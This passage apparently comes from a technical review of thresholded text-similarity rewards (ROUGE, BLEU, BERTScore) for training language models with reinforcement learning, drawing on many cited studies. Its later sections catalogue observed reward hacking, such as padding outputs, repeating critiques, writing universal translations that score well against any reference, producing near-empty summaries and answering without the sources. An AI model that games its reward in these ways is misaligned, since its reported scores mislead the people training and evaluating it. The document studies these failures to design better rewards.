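Most of the similarity scores agreed poorly with human judgments. But Santilli and colleagues tested them mainly at thresholds from earlier studies, and they blame poor thresholds for the cases with no agreement. A large language model acting as a judge and AlignScore, a smaller network trained to check factual consistency, agreed best. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which passes any answer that contains all the words of the stored answer in order. The researchers point out that a model can pass this rule by listing several answers if one of them is right, which would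 make the rule a flawed reward.

They also prove that random mistakes in the correctness labels make a comparison of detectors noisier but do not favour any detector. Mistakes bias the comparison if they depend on something that also affects the detectors, such as answer length. In reinforcement learning, the policy controls the length of its answers, so mistakes that depend on length can steer what it learns.

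*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common rule, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, and its error analysis includes two replies that no single threshold would both judge correctly. When the stored answer is "1813", the correct reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" shares only one of its twelve words with that answer, so it scores 0.15 and fails. When the stored answer is "24 episodes", the wrong reply "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes.

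Three people labelled 200 of a Mistral model's answers as right or wrong. Only 40 percent of the answers that failed the ROUGE-L threshold were wrong, compared with 74 percent of the answers that a language model rejected. Both methods caught 96 percent of the wrong answers.

The 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately chose cases in which ROUGE-L and the language model disagreed. (One passage describes all 200 as disagreements. This cannot be right, since each wrong answer would then be caught by exactly one method, and the two catch rates would add up to 100 percent.)

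The results for the full datasets do not have this problem, although the comparison is with GPT-4o mini's verdicts instead of people's. On questions from Google searches, the two measures gave these results:

| Model and prompt | Answers that passed the ROUGE-L threshold | Answers GPT-4o mini judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
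| Llama, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

In the first row, at least four fifths of the answers that GPT-4o mini accepted must have failed the threshold. Showing Mistral five short example answers nearly tripled its pass rate, while its accuracy as judged by GPT-4o mini fell slightly. The pass rate largely measured whether the model's answers were as short as the stored ones. A policy trained on this reward could therefore raise its pass rate by giving shorter answers, without getting more questions right.

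Totals can be similar even when the threshold passes some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, so the last row may be less accurate than it looks. On another set of questions, 22.0 percent of Llama's answers passed, but GPT-4o mini judged only 18.3 percent correct, so by its judgments at least one in six passing answers was wrong.

BERTScore also did not reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *The Illusion of Progress* reports how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, again using GPT-4o mini to judge correctness. Across two models and two kinds of prompt, this happened 73 to 85 percent of the time with BERTScore and 83 to 92 percent of the time with ROUGE-L. These figures do not depend on any threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not change them.

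This all concerns short factual answers, where the stored answer is often a few words long. A summary and its reference are usually closer in length, so fewer correct summaries should fall below the threshold. But people find it harder to judge whether a summary is correct, so the labels used to calibrate the threshold would be less reliable.

### Sweeps and percentiles

In a sweep, the trainer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that produces the best model. Each threshold needs a full training run, and the finished models must all be judged by the same standard. If the trainer scores each model by the pass rate at its own threshold, models trained with stricter thresholds look worse even when they are equally good.

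The sweep in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) may have this weakness. Over at most ten turns, a seven-billion-parameter model asks a simulated user which of two films they prefer, then estimates how much weight the user gives each film attribute. The reward compares preference vectors rather than texts. It is 1 if the cosine between the estimated and true weights exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

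They trained the model with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method from which GRPO developed. They also tried PPO with their own addition, which cuts a training conversation short once it stops producing useful information. The results are percentages of 300 test cases:

| Threshold | PPO | PPO with shortened conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33 | 63.00 |
| 0.88 | 42.00 | 49.00 |
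| 0.90 | 33.67 | 37.67 |
| 0.95 | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that thresholds from 0.85 to 0.90 work well and that 0.95 makes passes too rare for the model to learn. They do not say which threshold they used to test each model, but they generally match the reward to the test measure, which suggests that they scored each model at its own training threshold. If so, the percentages would fall as the threshold rises even if all four models were identical, because fewer estimates reach a higher cosine.

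The drop from 55 to 34 percent is therefore weak evidence that the stricter thresholds hurt learning. The near-zero result at 0.95 could mean that the model failed to learn, but it could also mean that most of its estimates have cosines near 0.88. Testing every model at every threshold, as in the bounding-box experiment, would distinguish between the two explanations. Training did improve results at 0.88, since the untrained model passed 23.67 percent of the time.

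A trainer can choose a pass rate first and set the threshold to match. If the threshold is the 70th percentile of the starting model's scores, 30 percent of its outputs pass. With groups of eight, only about 6 percent of groups would then have identical rewards and give no training signal, provided the pass rate is similar for every prompt. If the encoder or the rescaling changes, the trainer can recompute the percentile instead of guessing a new threshold.

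Setting the threshold at a percentile serves only the first of the two aims. Thirty percent of a poor model's outputs will pass even if all of them are bad. The pass rate also rises as the model improves, so the trainer may want to recompute the threshold from time to time. If the trainer does this constantly, the reward becomes purely relative, because the top 30 percent of recent outputs always pass, however good they are.

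In the film task, Zou and colleagues used percentiles for a different decision, when to cut a conversation short. One version of their rule ended the conversation when the model's estimate had changed little over several turns, with the cutoff set at a percentile of earlier changes. When they recomputed the cutoff every six training steps, the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 90th percentiles gave pass rates of 43.67, 44.33, 60.33, 43.67 and 39.67, compared with 42.00 for ordinary PPO.

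The 60th percentile was 16 points better than the neighbouring percentiles. Either the method is very sensitive to the percentile, or that training run was lucky. Either way, the researchers had to run a sweep to find the best percentile, as they would for an ordinary threshold.

### A threshold that rises during training

A trainer can also start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as the model improves. An early example is Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced for machine translation in 2023. The model writes many translations, and a learned quality metric scores them. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the translations that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the smaller set. Because the translations are already scored, the trainer can count how many would pass a threshold before choosing it.

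Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, use a rising threshold in one of the few experiments with a thresholded text-similarity reward. Their method, RCPA, teaches a seven-billion-parameter model that reads images and text to work in a new field without losing its general abilities. The similarity score mixes three parts:

$$S = 0.6\,S_{\text{meaning}} + 0.28\,S_{\text{consistency}} + 0.12\,S_{\text{entities}}$$

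The similarity score S has three parts. The first is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the output and the reference text. The second comes from a network trained on natural language inference, which checks whether the two texts imply or contradict each other. The third measures how well their named entities match. The reward is +1 if S exceeds the threshold and −1 otherwise.

With plain GRPO, a reward of −1 for failing has the same effect as 0. In RCPA the choice matters because the method multiplies each prompt's advantages by 1/(1.5 + r̄), where r̄ is the average reward of the group. If one output in eight passes, r̄ is −0.75 and the multiplier is 1.33. If seven pass, the multiplier is 0.44, so the prompt the model mostly fails gets three times the weight of the one it mostly passes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the ratio would be about 1.5.

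RCPA makes the task easier at first in two ways. The model receives the beginning of the reference answer and has to write only the rest, and the threshold starts low. If s is the current step and N the total number of steps, the schedule is

$$\text{share of answer supplied} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{16s}{N}\right), \qquad \tau(s) = 0.7 + 0.1\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{16s}{N}\right)$$

At the start, the model receives the whole answer and only has to stop. After one thirty-second of the steps, it receives half the answer and the threshold is 0.75. After one sixteenth, it receives none of the answer and the threshold stays at 0.8 for the remaining steps, although the paper puts the easier phase at 28 percent of training time. The paper also swaps the two threshold values in one place, giving 0.8 as the minimum and 0.7 as the maximum, but its parameter study and its description of the method both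 have the threshold rising.

Yan and colleagues chose these thresholds by testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared the results using a combination of four automatic metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, that measure how closely the outputs match reference texts. They did not use human ratings, so people may not consider an answer good even if it scores above 0.8.

They tested RCPA on everyday image captions, geometry problems and chest X-ray reports. The table gives BLEU-1, which counts matching single words. The second row uses the thresholded reward without the supplied beginnings, the rising threshold or the extra weight for hard prompts:

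| Training | Captions | Geometry | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.386 | 0.116 |
| Thresholded reward alone | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.118 |
| RCPA | 0.748 | 0.600 | 0.334 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.758 | 0.610 | 0.340 |

On chest X-rays, training with the thresholded reward alone barely improved the score, while RCPA nearly tripled it. Yan and colleagues attribute such failures to the starting model's lack of knowledge of the field, so it can't write answers that earn a reward. If so, most groups would contain no rewarded answers and give no training signal, but the paper doesn't report how many outputs passed the threshold.

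Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers scored slightly higher than RCPA in all three fields, but it lowered the model's score on MME, a general test of image understanding, much more. After training on X-rays, the MME score fell from 2,333 to 1,623 with supervised fine-tuning and to 2,321 with RCPA. After training on captions, it was 735 with supervised fine-tuning and 2,289 with RCPA.

The rising threshold may have contributed little to these results. In an ablation on captions, the supplied beginnings and the rising threshold together mattered more than the weighting of hard prompts, but the researchers did not test the two separately. Another comparison suggests that the reference answers themselves contributed. After one round of supervised training on the X-ray answers, followed by training with the thresholded reward, the model reached a BLEU-1 of 0.338, about the same as with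 RCPA. With a tenth of a round of supervised training, it reached 0.272. General ability suffered in both cases, with MME scores of 1,711 and 1,989.

The model apparently had to be shown reference answers, either as training examples or as beginnings to complete. Giving it beginnings did less damage to its other abilities. It is less clear how useful the X-ray reports became, because the evaluation used automatic metrics to compare them with reference reports, and no radiologists read them.

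### Thresholds for each prompt, and several levels of credit

A single threshold is unlikely to suit every prompt. Correct answers to a narrow question tend to resemble each other closely, while good answers to an open question may share few words. The same τ can therefore be too lenient for the narrow question and too strict for the open one.

Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, set a separate threshold for each open-ended question about a satellite image. They do not measure similarity between texts. Instead, a learned model f scores how good an answer is for the image, and the reference answer's own score serves as the threshold:

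$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\kappa\,(f(y) - f(y^*))} & \text{if } f(y) > f(y^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer gets no reward unless it beats the reference answer. The reward then rises towards 1 as the margin grows, at a rate set by the constant κ. If κ is 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.39 and a margin of 2 gives 0.86. Muhtar and colleagues wanted the policy to improve on the reference answer, not just earn credit for the least bad of several poor attempts.

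Adding this reward raised accuracy from 65.7 to 69.1 percent on a benchmark of questions about satellite images. The comparison model received rewards only for questions with definite answers, so the gain could come from the extra training on open questions rather than from the choice of threshold.

A similarity reward can't copy this method directly, because the reference text is perfectly similar to itself and no output could beat that score. If the trainer has two reference texts for a prompt, it could use the similarity between them as the threshold. An output would then pass if it were at least as similar to one reference as the other reference is. The trainer could also set each prompt's threshold at a percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt. This would even out the pass rates, but it would set the lowest thresholds on the prompts where the model scores worst, and so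 reward bad answers there.

Several thresholds can also apply to the same output. If passing each of K thresholds adds 1/K to the reward, the expected reward is the average of the K pass rates. With thresholds of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the four answers about autumn leaves, which scored 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.61, receive rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The correct answer in different words, which received no reward under the single threshold of 0.85, now receives twice as much as the vague one.

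With a stepped reward, a group provides no learning signal only if all its outputs fall between the same two thresholds. However, more variation in rewards does not guarantee more learning. In the search-query experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a stepped reward nearly tripled the share of groups with differing rewards but hardly improved the search results.

A related design pays nothing up to a threshold and gives graded credit above it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used it to teach a four-billion-parameter model to translate Tibetan into Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines:

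$$r_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

Here s is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the output and the reference text. With τ at 0.80, the four answers about leaves would receive rewards of 0.40, 0.20, 0 and 0, and their GRPO advantages would be 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The second answer now gets a positive advantage, and because the reward keeps rising above the threshold, training can still improve answers that already pass. The reward also doesn't jump at the threshold, so an answer just above it receives only slightly more than one just below.

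Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, then set τ to the minimum similarity that the fine-tuned model reached. They do not report the value. Like the percentile method, this bases the threshold on what the model can already do. They also added a reward for keeping to one language. When they removed it from a version that combined BLEU and embedding similarity, the average similarity of the translations fell from 0.62 to 0.23, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

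Reinforcement learning raised average similarity from 0.56 to 0.72 for translations and from 0.58 to 0.64 for headlines. Some increase is to be expected because similarity was the reward. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose for translations, from 0.40 to 0.45.

The language model GPT-5.2 then compared the outputs with those of a model that had only supervised training, on the same full dataset. It preferred the reinforcement-learning model's headlines in 51.2 percent of cases and the supervised model's in 35.1 percent. For translations, it preferred the reinforcement-learning model's output in 33.5 percent of cases and the supervised model's in 59.2 percent. No people judged the outputs. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the threshold, so the threshold's effect on these results is unknown.

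## What models learn to write under a similarity reward

A similarity reward usefully trains a model to stay on the subject of the question, because an off-topic answer has little in common with the reference text. It also moves the model towards the reference's format, length and vocabulary, since matching them raises the score. With BERTScore, replacing a word with a synonym lowers the score only slightly, so the model can still vary its phrasing somewhat.

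These effects follow from how the scores work, and one experiment measured the effect on vocabulary. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers to a prompt, write a critique and pick the better answer. Part of the reward depended on how closely the critique resembled one that a person had written. The resulting critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in those of a model rewarded only for picking the right answer. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

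However, training a model to produce more similar text does not guarantee that it preserves more of the content. In their work on reconstructing texts from a model's internal activations, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 18,295 pairs of reconstructions to prefer the one with the higher BERTScore. The model's BERTScore hardly changed, and its reconstructions preserved slightly less of the gist and the details. When they instead chose the pairs using a language model's judgments of gist or detail, both gist and detail improved, although BERTScore fell. This was preference training on fixed pairs, so the model could not search for new ways to raise the score.

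Reinforcement learning gives it that chance. Most of the exploits researchers have observed arose under graded rewards, and several involved learned metrics other than BERTScore, so any account of what a threshold would have done in those cases is mostly inference.

### Padding and repetition

A model that is unsure what the reference contains can raise its recall by writing more. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model had to name the emotions in a video. The graded score ignored synonyms, so adding them did not lower it, and each additional emotion was another chance of a match. The model learned to write long lists, so the researchers multiplied the score by a length penalty based on the number of emotion words in the output and in the reference.

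Wang and colleagues had the same problem with critiques. They used a language model to extract the arguments from each critique and match them with a person's arguments. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, recall identified the sound ones at least as accurately as F1 did, whichever language model did the matching. But when they trained with recall, the model wrote too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Testing recall on a fixed set of texts had not shown how easily a model could exploit it.

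They then switched to F1, which also falls when the model makes arguments that the person did not make. A correct choice between the two answers earned 1, plus a bonus if F1 exceeded 0.5. This bonus is a thresholded text-similarity reward, although GPT-5 mini did the matching instead of BERTScore. In longer training runs, the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long and the reward for critiques kept rising, but it chose the right answer less often.

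A threshold does not necessarily limit repetition, because repeating a matching point could turn a failing critique into a passing one. Suppose the person makes two points, and the model matches one of them and adds two unrelated points. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, so the critique fails. If the model writes the matching point three times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 3/5 and F1 to 0.55, so the critique passes. With four unrelated points, the model would need five copies. The number needed depends on the person's critique, which the model isn't given, and writing more copies increases the number of prompts on which it passes.

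Wang and colleagues told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before calculating the similarity. They also withheld the bonus when the model chose the wrong answer. The complete method averaged 63.4 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.8 when wrong choices could also earn the bonus and 61.6 without any reward for critiques. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, but its seven individual scores average 63.4.) Some runs also used a second network that learned to predict the reward, so the repetition may have exploited that network too.

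In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the matching rule so that repetition earns no credit. They trained models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model tries each task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the longest successful attempt becomes the reference, and steps in the failed attempts earn partial credit for resembling steps in the reference.

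A separate neural network gives each pair of steps a similarity M between 0 and 1. A failed step earns credit only if M is at least 0.6 and the matching reference step comes after every reference step that has already earned credit. The credit is

$$\text{credit} = \frac{M - 0.4}{1 - 0.4}$$

A match of 0.6 earns 0.33, and a perfect match earns 1. Suppose the steps in the reference, a successful attempt, are opening the fridge, taking an apple and heating it. A failed attempt that repeats the first step five times earns credit for it only once. An attempt's total credit cannot exceed the number of steps in the reference, regardless of its length.

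A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 93.7 percent of tasks with this rule and 90.1 percent without it, when the same reference step could earn credit repeatedly. The standard deviations over three training runs were 4.1 and 1.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Success rose most on tasks that involved placing two objects (from 77.8 to 90.9 percent) and examining an object (from 66.5 to 88.6 percent). The model did slightly better without the rule on three of the six kinds of task.

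An equivalent rule for similarity rewards on whole texts would credit each point in the reference only once. Repeating a point would then earn no extra reward, but irrelevant additions would still go unpenalized. If the scorer also required the points to appear in the reference's order, good answers that ordered them differently would lose credit. The rule also depends on accurate matching. Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement on mathematics and code, which they attribute to a similarity network that could not reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

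### Text that scores well against almost any reference

A model can also exploit a metric by producing outputs that score well whatever the reference contains. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They started with translation models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, then trained them further on various metrics. For each source sentence, their method gave 12 candidate translations graded rather than binary scores and made the better-scoring ones more probable.

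Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT, a metric that predicts human ratings, raised its BLEURT score by 15 percent, but its BLEU score fell to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two almost identical texts praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the source sentence. One of these texts had a BLEURT score of 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you".

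A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it, learned a different universal translation and often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT gave them high scores because its own training data came partly from translation corpora. They suspect that because BARTScore is based on a language model's probabilities, it gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. They did not retrain either metric to test these explanations.

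Training on BERTScore did not cause a collapse in the same experiment. For English to German, it raised BERTScore and BLEU by 0.7 percent each, and COMET, another learned metric, by 4.6 percent. BERTScore compares individual tokens, so an unrelated sentence has less chance of scoring well. But the test was mild, because the BERTScore model reached its best score after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for the BLEURT model, and the candidates came from beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs and so tends to avoid strange ones. GRPO samples more varied text and may run for thousands of steps, so it could lead to exploits that did not appear in this experiment.

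Combining BLEURT with BERTScore prevented the collapse, and the model again gave nearly every test sentence its own translation. Combining metrics protects against a flaw only if the metrics do not share it. Mixing the BLEURT reward with ordinary next-word training, with the reward making up 40 to 60 percent of the objective, also prevented the collapse.

BLEURT alone would have shown a large improvement. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) uses the term "metric interference" for this problem, in which optimizing and evaluating a system with the same metric makes the system look better than it is. Later learned metrics also have weaknesses. *Mending the Holes* (2026) shows that MetricX, a translation metric, fails in various ways, and reports that these failures lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

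### Small errors that training amplifies

A metric can be accurate on nearly all existing texts and still be a poor reward, because training moves the model towards texts that the metric scores wrongly. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identify three causes of this problem in rewards learned from human annotations: systematic labelling errors, accidental patterns in correctly labelled data, and kinds of text missing from the data.

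To study labelling errors, researchers turned Sudoku into a text-generation task. The model received the first part of a completed grid and had to write the remaining numbers. The reward was a neural network's estimate of the probability that the whole grid was valid. This network was trained on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that the researchers had deliberately labelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other training grid did.

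The network was right on 99.3 percent of held-out grids. But after reinforcement learning, about 85 percent of the model's outputs ended in 7. The average reward exceeded 0.8, although fewer than 15 percent of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled as valid completed 74.7 percent correctly.

Accidental patterns in the reward distorted a model's Chinese-to-English translations. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and a network learned from these marks to reward individual words. The experts had found no error in 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("..."), so ellipses earned high rewards, and more than three quarters of the model's translations eventually contained one. In another run, the model overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had seldom marked as wrong, writing for example that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

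The third cause, missing coverage, appeared in summarization. The reward network scored summaries for faithfulness to several news articles, but every summary in its training data had at least seven tokens. The model learned to write near-empty summaries, and more than 90 percent of them had at most two tokens.

BLEURT, the only reward in these experiments that compared outputs with reference texts, also had gaps in its training data, which contained very few long or repetitive translations. For long source texts, translations scored 42.7 on average when more than 40 percent of their three-word sequences were repeats, and 42.3 when less than 20 percent were. Reinforcement learning raised BLEURT scores and made translations of long texts more repetitive, even with a strong KL penalty.

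BERTScore does not learn from human ratings, so labelling errors and accidental patterns in ratings can't affect it directly. But its encoder learned mainly from ordinary text and may give misleading vectors for the odd text that a policy produces. Pang and colleagues recommend repeatedly collecting human judgments of the policy's latest outputs and using them to update the reward. New judgments could reveal that a policy is exploiting BERTScore, but they would not change the score.

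### The right words without the evidence

A similarity score depends only on the final answer, so an answer based on a source scores the same as an identical one that the model remembered or guessed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this problem in a four-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching documents. The reward was the answer's token-level F1, without a threshold.

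The model often answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and then ignored the results. In a later test with F1 as the only reward, it made many redundant searches, which the reward didn't penalize, and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

Verma had also tried adding a reward for grounding, measured by comparing the answer with the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Simply adding these to F1 created another exploit, because a wrong answer could still receive the grounding reward. By step 1,000, the grounding measure had reached about 88 percent and the total reward about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

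The solution was to make the additional terms depend on F1. If b is the grounding reward minus the penalties and σ is the logistic function, the new reward is

$$r = F_1 + F_1\, \sigma(F_1)\, b$$

When F1 is 0, b has no effect. Its weight is 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The model can no longer earn reward for a wrong answer that looks well grounded, but it also receives no penalty for useless searches when the answer is completely wrong.

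A thresholded version would count b in full when the answer passes and ignore it otherwise. Verma prefers the gradual version because it gives some credit to an answer that is almost right. (Verma also argues that a smooth reward is differentiable, but policy-gradient training does not need a differentiable reward.) Neither version helps if almost every answer has an F1 of 0, because the model then receives no signal about grounding.

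Verma reports that the gated reward stopped the hacking, but the evidence comes from one developer's project. A run meant to test the effect of removing only the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618.

### What the threshold changes

A threshold removes the incentive to push a trick further once an output passes, and one experiment suggests that this can stabilize training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a neural network's scores as the reward for answers that a program could check. With the graded scores, the trained model reached a higher accuracy than in any of the paper's runs with labelled answers, but its response length also changed, and the gain did not last. Verbatim repetition stayed at or below 1 percent and the randomness of its outputs barely changed, so these common warning signs did not reveal the decline.

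When a cut-off turned the scores into a binary reward, response length stayed within 13 percent of its starting value for 310 steps. Three runs continued for more than 300 steps without drifting, although they did not reach the same peak accuracy. This supports the idea that a threshold can limit drift, but the scores did not measure similarity to a reference text. The repeated critiques are a counterexample, because the model learned to exploit a thresholded similarity reward. A threshold can limit how far a model exploits a trick, but it still rewards any trick that turns a fail into a pass.

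It also makes all passing texts equally valuable. Suppose the reference text is "The bridge will close on 14 May and reopen on 2 June", and the model writes three answers. The similarity scores below are invented, and the last three columns give the GRPO advantages:

| Answer | Score | Graded reward | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cannot cross the bridge between 14 May and 2 June. | 0.91 | −0.07 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
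| The bridge will close on 14 May and reopen on 12 June. | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| The bridge will close for a short time. | 0.86 | −1.19 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

The graded reward favours the answer with the wrong date and slightly discourages the correct paraphrase. A threshold of 0.90 is an improvement because it gives both answers the same reward. In this example, raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the reward worse, because only the wrong answer then earns it.

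An exact copy of the reference scores 1, so its graded reward is 0.03 higher than the reward for the version with the wrong date. This slightly favors the correct date once a model already uses the reference's wording. Under either threshold, both versions get the same reward, so the correct date is no longer favored. The same applies to a missing "not" if the score stays above τ.

A model that cannot produce the correct date could therefore learn the usual form of such announcements and guess the rest. If every guess passes, the model earns no extra reward for giving the right date or expressing uncertainty. This prediction is based on the form of the reward, and the experiments described above did not test whether thresholded BERTScore training increases errors in numbers or negations.

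Leaving out content can also have little effect on a similarity score. *Sci2Pol* (2025) took a policy brief that a Llama model had written from a scientific paper, deleted one section after another, starting with the policy implications, and compared the remainder with an expert's brief. BERTScore stayed high even after large deletions, while ROUGE fell sharply when a section was rephrased without changing its meaning. *Sci2Pol* gives this as a single example and did not train a model on either score. But if the shortened brief still passed, a thresholded reward would give the model no reason to write the missing sections.

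The same reasoning gives different answers for the exploits that researchers have observed:

| Exploit | Reward when observed | Expected effect of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listing extra items | Graded emotion score; recall of critiques | Removes the gain once an output passes, but extra items can still help uncertain outputs pass |
| Repeating a point | F1 of critiques, with a threshold in the published reward | Did not prevent repetition in this case |
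| Using one text for many prompts | Graded BLEURT and BARTScore | No protection if the text passes against most references |
| Overusing a favoured word or symbol | Graded scores from learned networks | Helps only if the pattern is not enough to make bad outputs pass |
| Answering without using sources | Graded token-level F1 | None, because the score does not depend on the sources |

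## Whether higher similarity scores mean text that people prefer

A similarity score can rise during training without the text getting better, even when the model isn't obviously exploiting the score. Researchers found this early on by asking people to compare texts from before and after reinforcement learning.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues trained an English-to-French model in the ordinary way and then with a graded reward closely related to BLEU. The second stage raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale of 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44.

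A year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher reported a wider gap between similarity scores and human ratings in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Training with ROUGE as a graded reward raised their news summarizer's ROUGE-1 score, which counts matching single words, from 38.3 to 41.2, but readers' average readability rating fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. Combining the ROUGE reward with next-word training gave a lower ROUGE-1 score than the reward alone, 39.9, but the highest readability rating of the three models, 7.04.

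Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes how such failures led researchers to move from metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE, to metrics that compare meaning, and says the newer metrics led to much less reward hacking. This improvement does not establish whether people prefer the trained model to the one it started from.

### Agreement before and after training

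Metric developers usually test whether human judges prefer the higher-scoring texts in a fixed collection. But someone training a model on the score needs to know whether people will prefer what the model writes after training.

The two are connected, but loosely. Write q(y) for the rating people would give an output y, and r(y) for its reward. If the KL penalty is strong, so that training moves the model only slightly, the average rating under the best policy changes by approximately

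$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[q] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(q, r)$$

The covariance is positive if, among the starting model's outputs for a prompt, the ones people prefer tend to earn more reward.

A fixed collection usually pairs texts from different systems, and the two texts can differ a lot in quality. Two outputs from the same model are often much closer. Suppose a metric agrees with people on 90 percent of pairs with a clear winner and 55 percent of close pairs. Its overall agreement is 72.5 percent on a test where half of the pairs have a clear winner, but 58.5 percent on pairs from a single model if only a tenth of them do.

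The approximation also becomes unreliable as training continues, because the covariance may be smaller or even negative among the higher-scoring texts that the model learns to write.

### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, and left out the cases that users had called a tie. Because the prompts had no reference answers, the researchers had other language models write some. They then checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen:

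| Rule for choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Take the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

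The paper gives both figures for the larger reward model. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references came close to the reward models. The comparison with length is more telling, because choosing the longer answer was right 65.1 percent of the time, more often than BLEU with a reference from a weak model.

A stronger model did not always write a better reference. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the difference in length was larger (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that in a long reference, the many word sequences that match neither answer outweigh the few that distinguish the two answers.

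BERTScore and ROUGE-L, with one reference from Claude, matched users' preferences about as often as BLEU did. An average of BLEU and a reward model's score matched them more often than either alone. BLEU was weakest on mathematics and reasoning, where the same correct result can be written in many ways.

### What training on BLEU achieved

The researchers then used BLEU as a graded GRPO reward. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they picked the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written a little under half of the reference answers in the pool, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. GPT-4.1 mini graded the trained models on four benchmarks of general requests. These are the average scores:

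| Starting model | Before | BLEU reward | Reward model | Supervised training | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models, with results close to those from an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Supervised models trained on the same reference answers for the same number of steps did about as well or better. After a single pass through the data, which takes far fewer steps, the supervised models scored 40.0, 32.2 and 33.2. The BLEU reward therefore seems to be another way of learning from good reference answers, and the table contains little evidence that the models learned anything from it that they could not have learned from the references directly.

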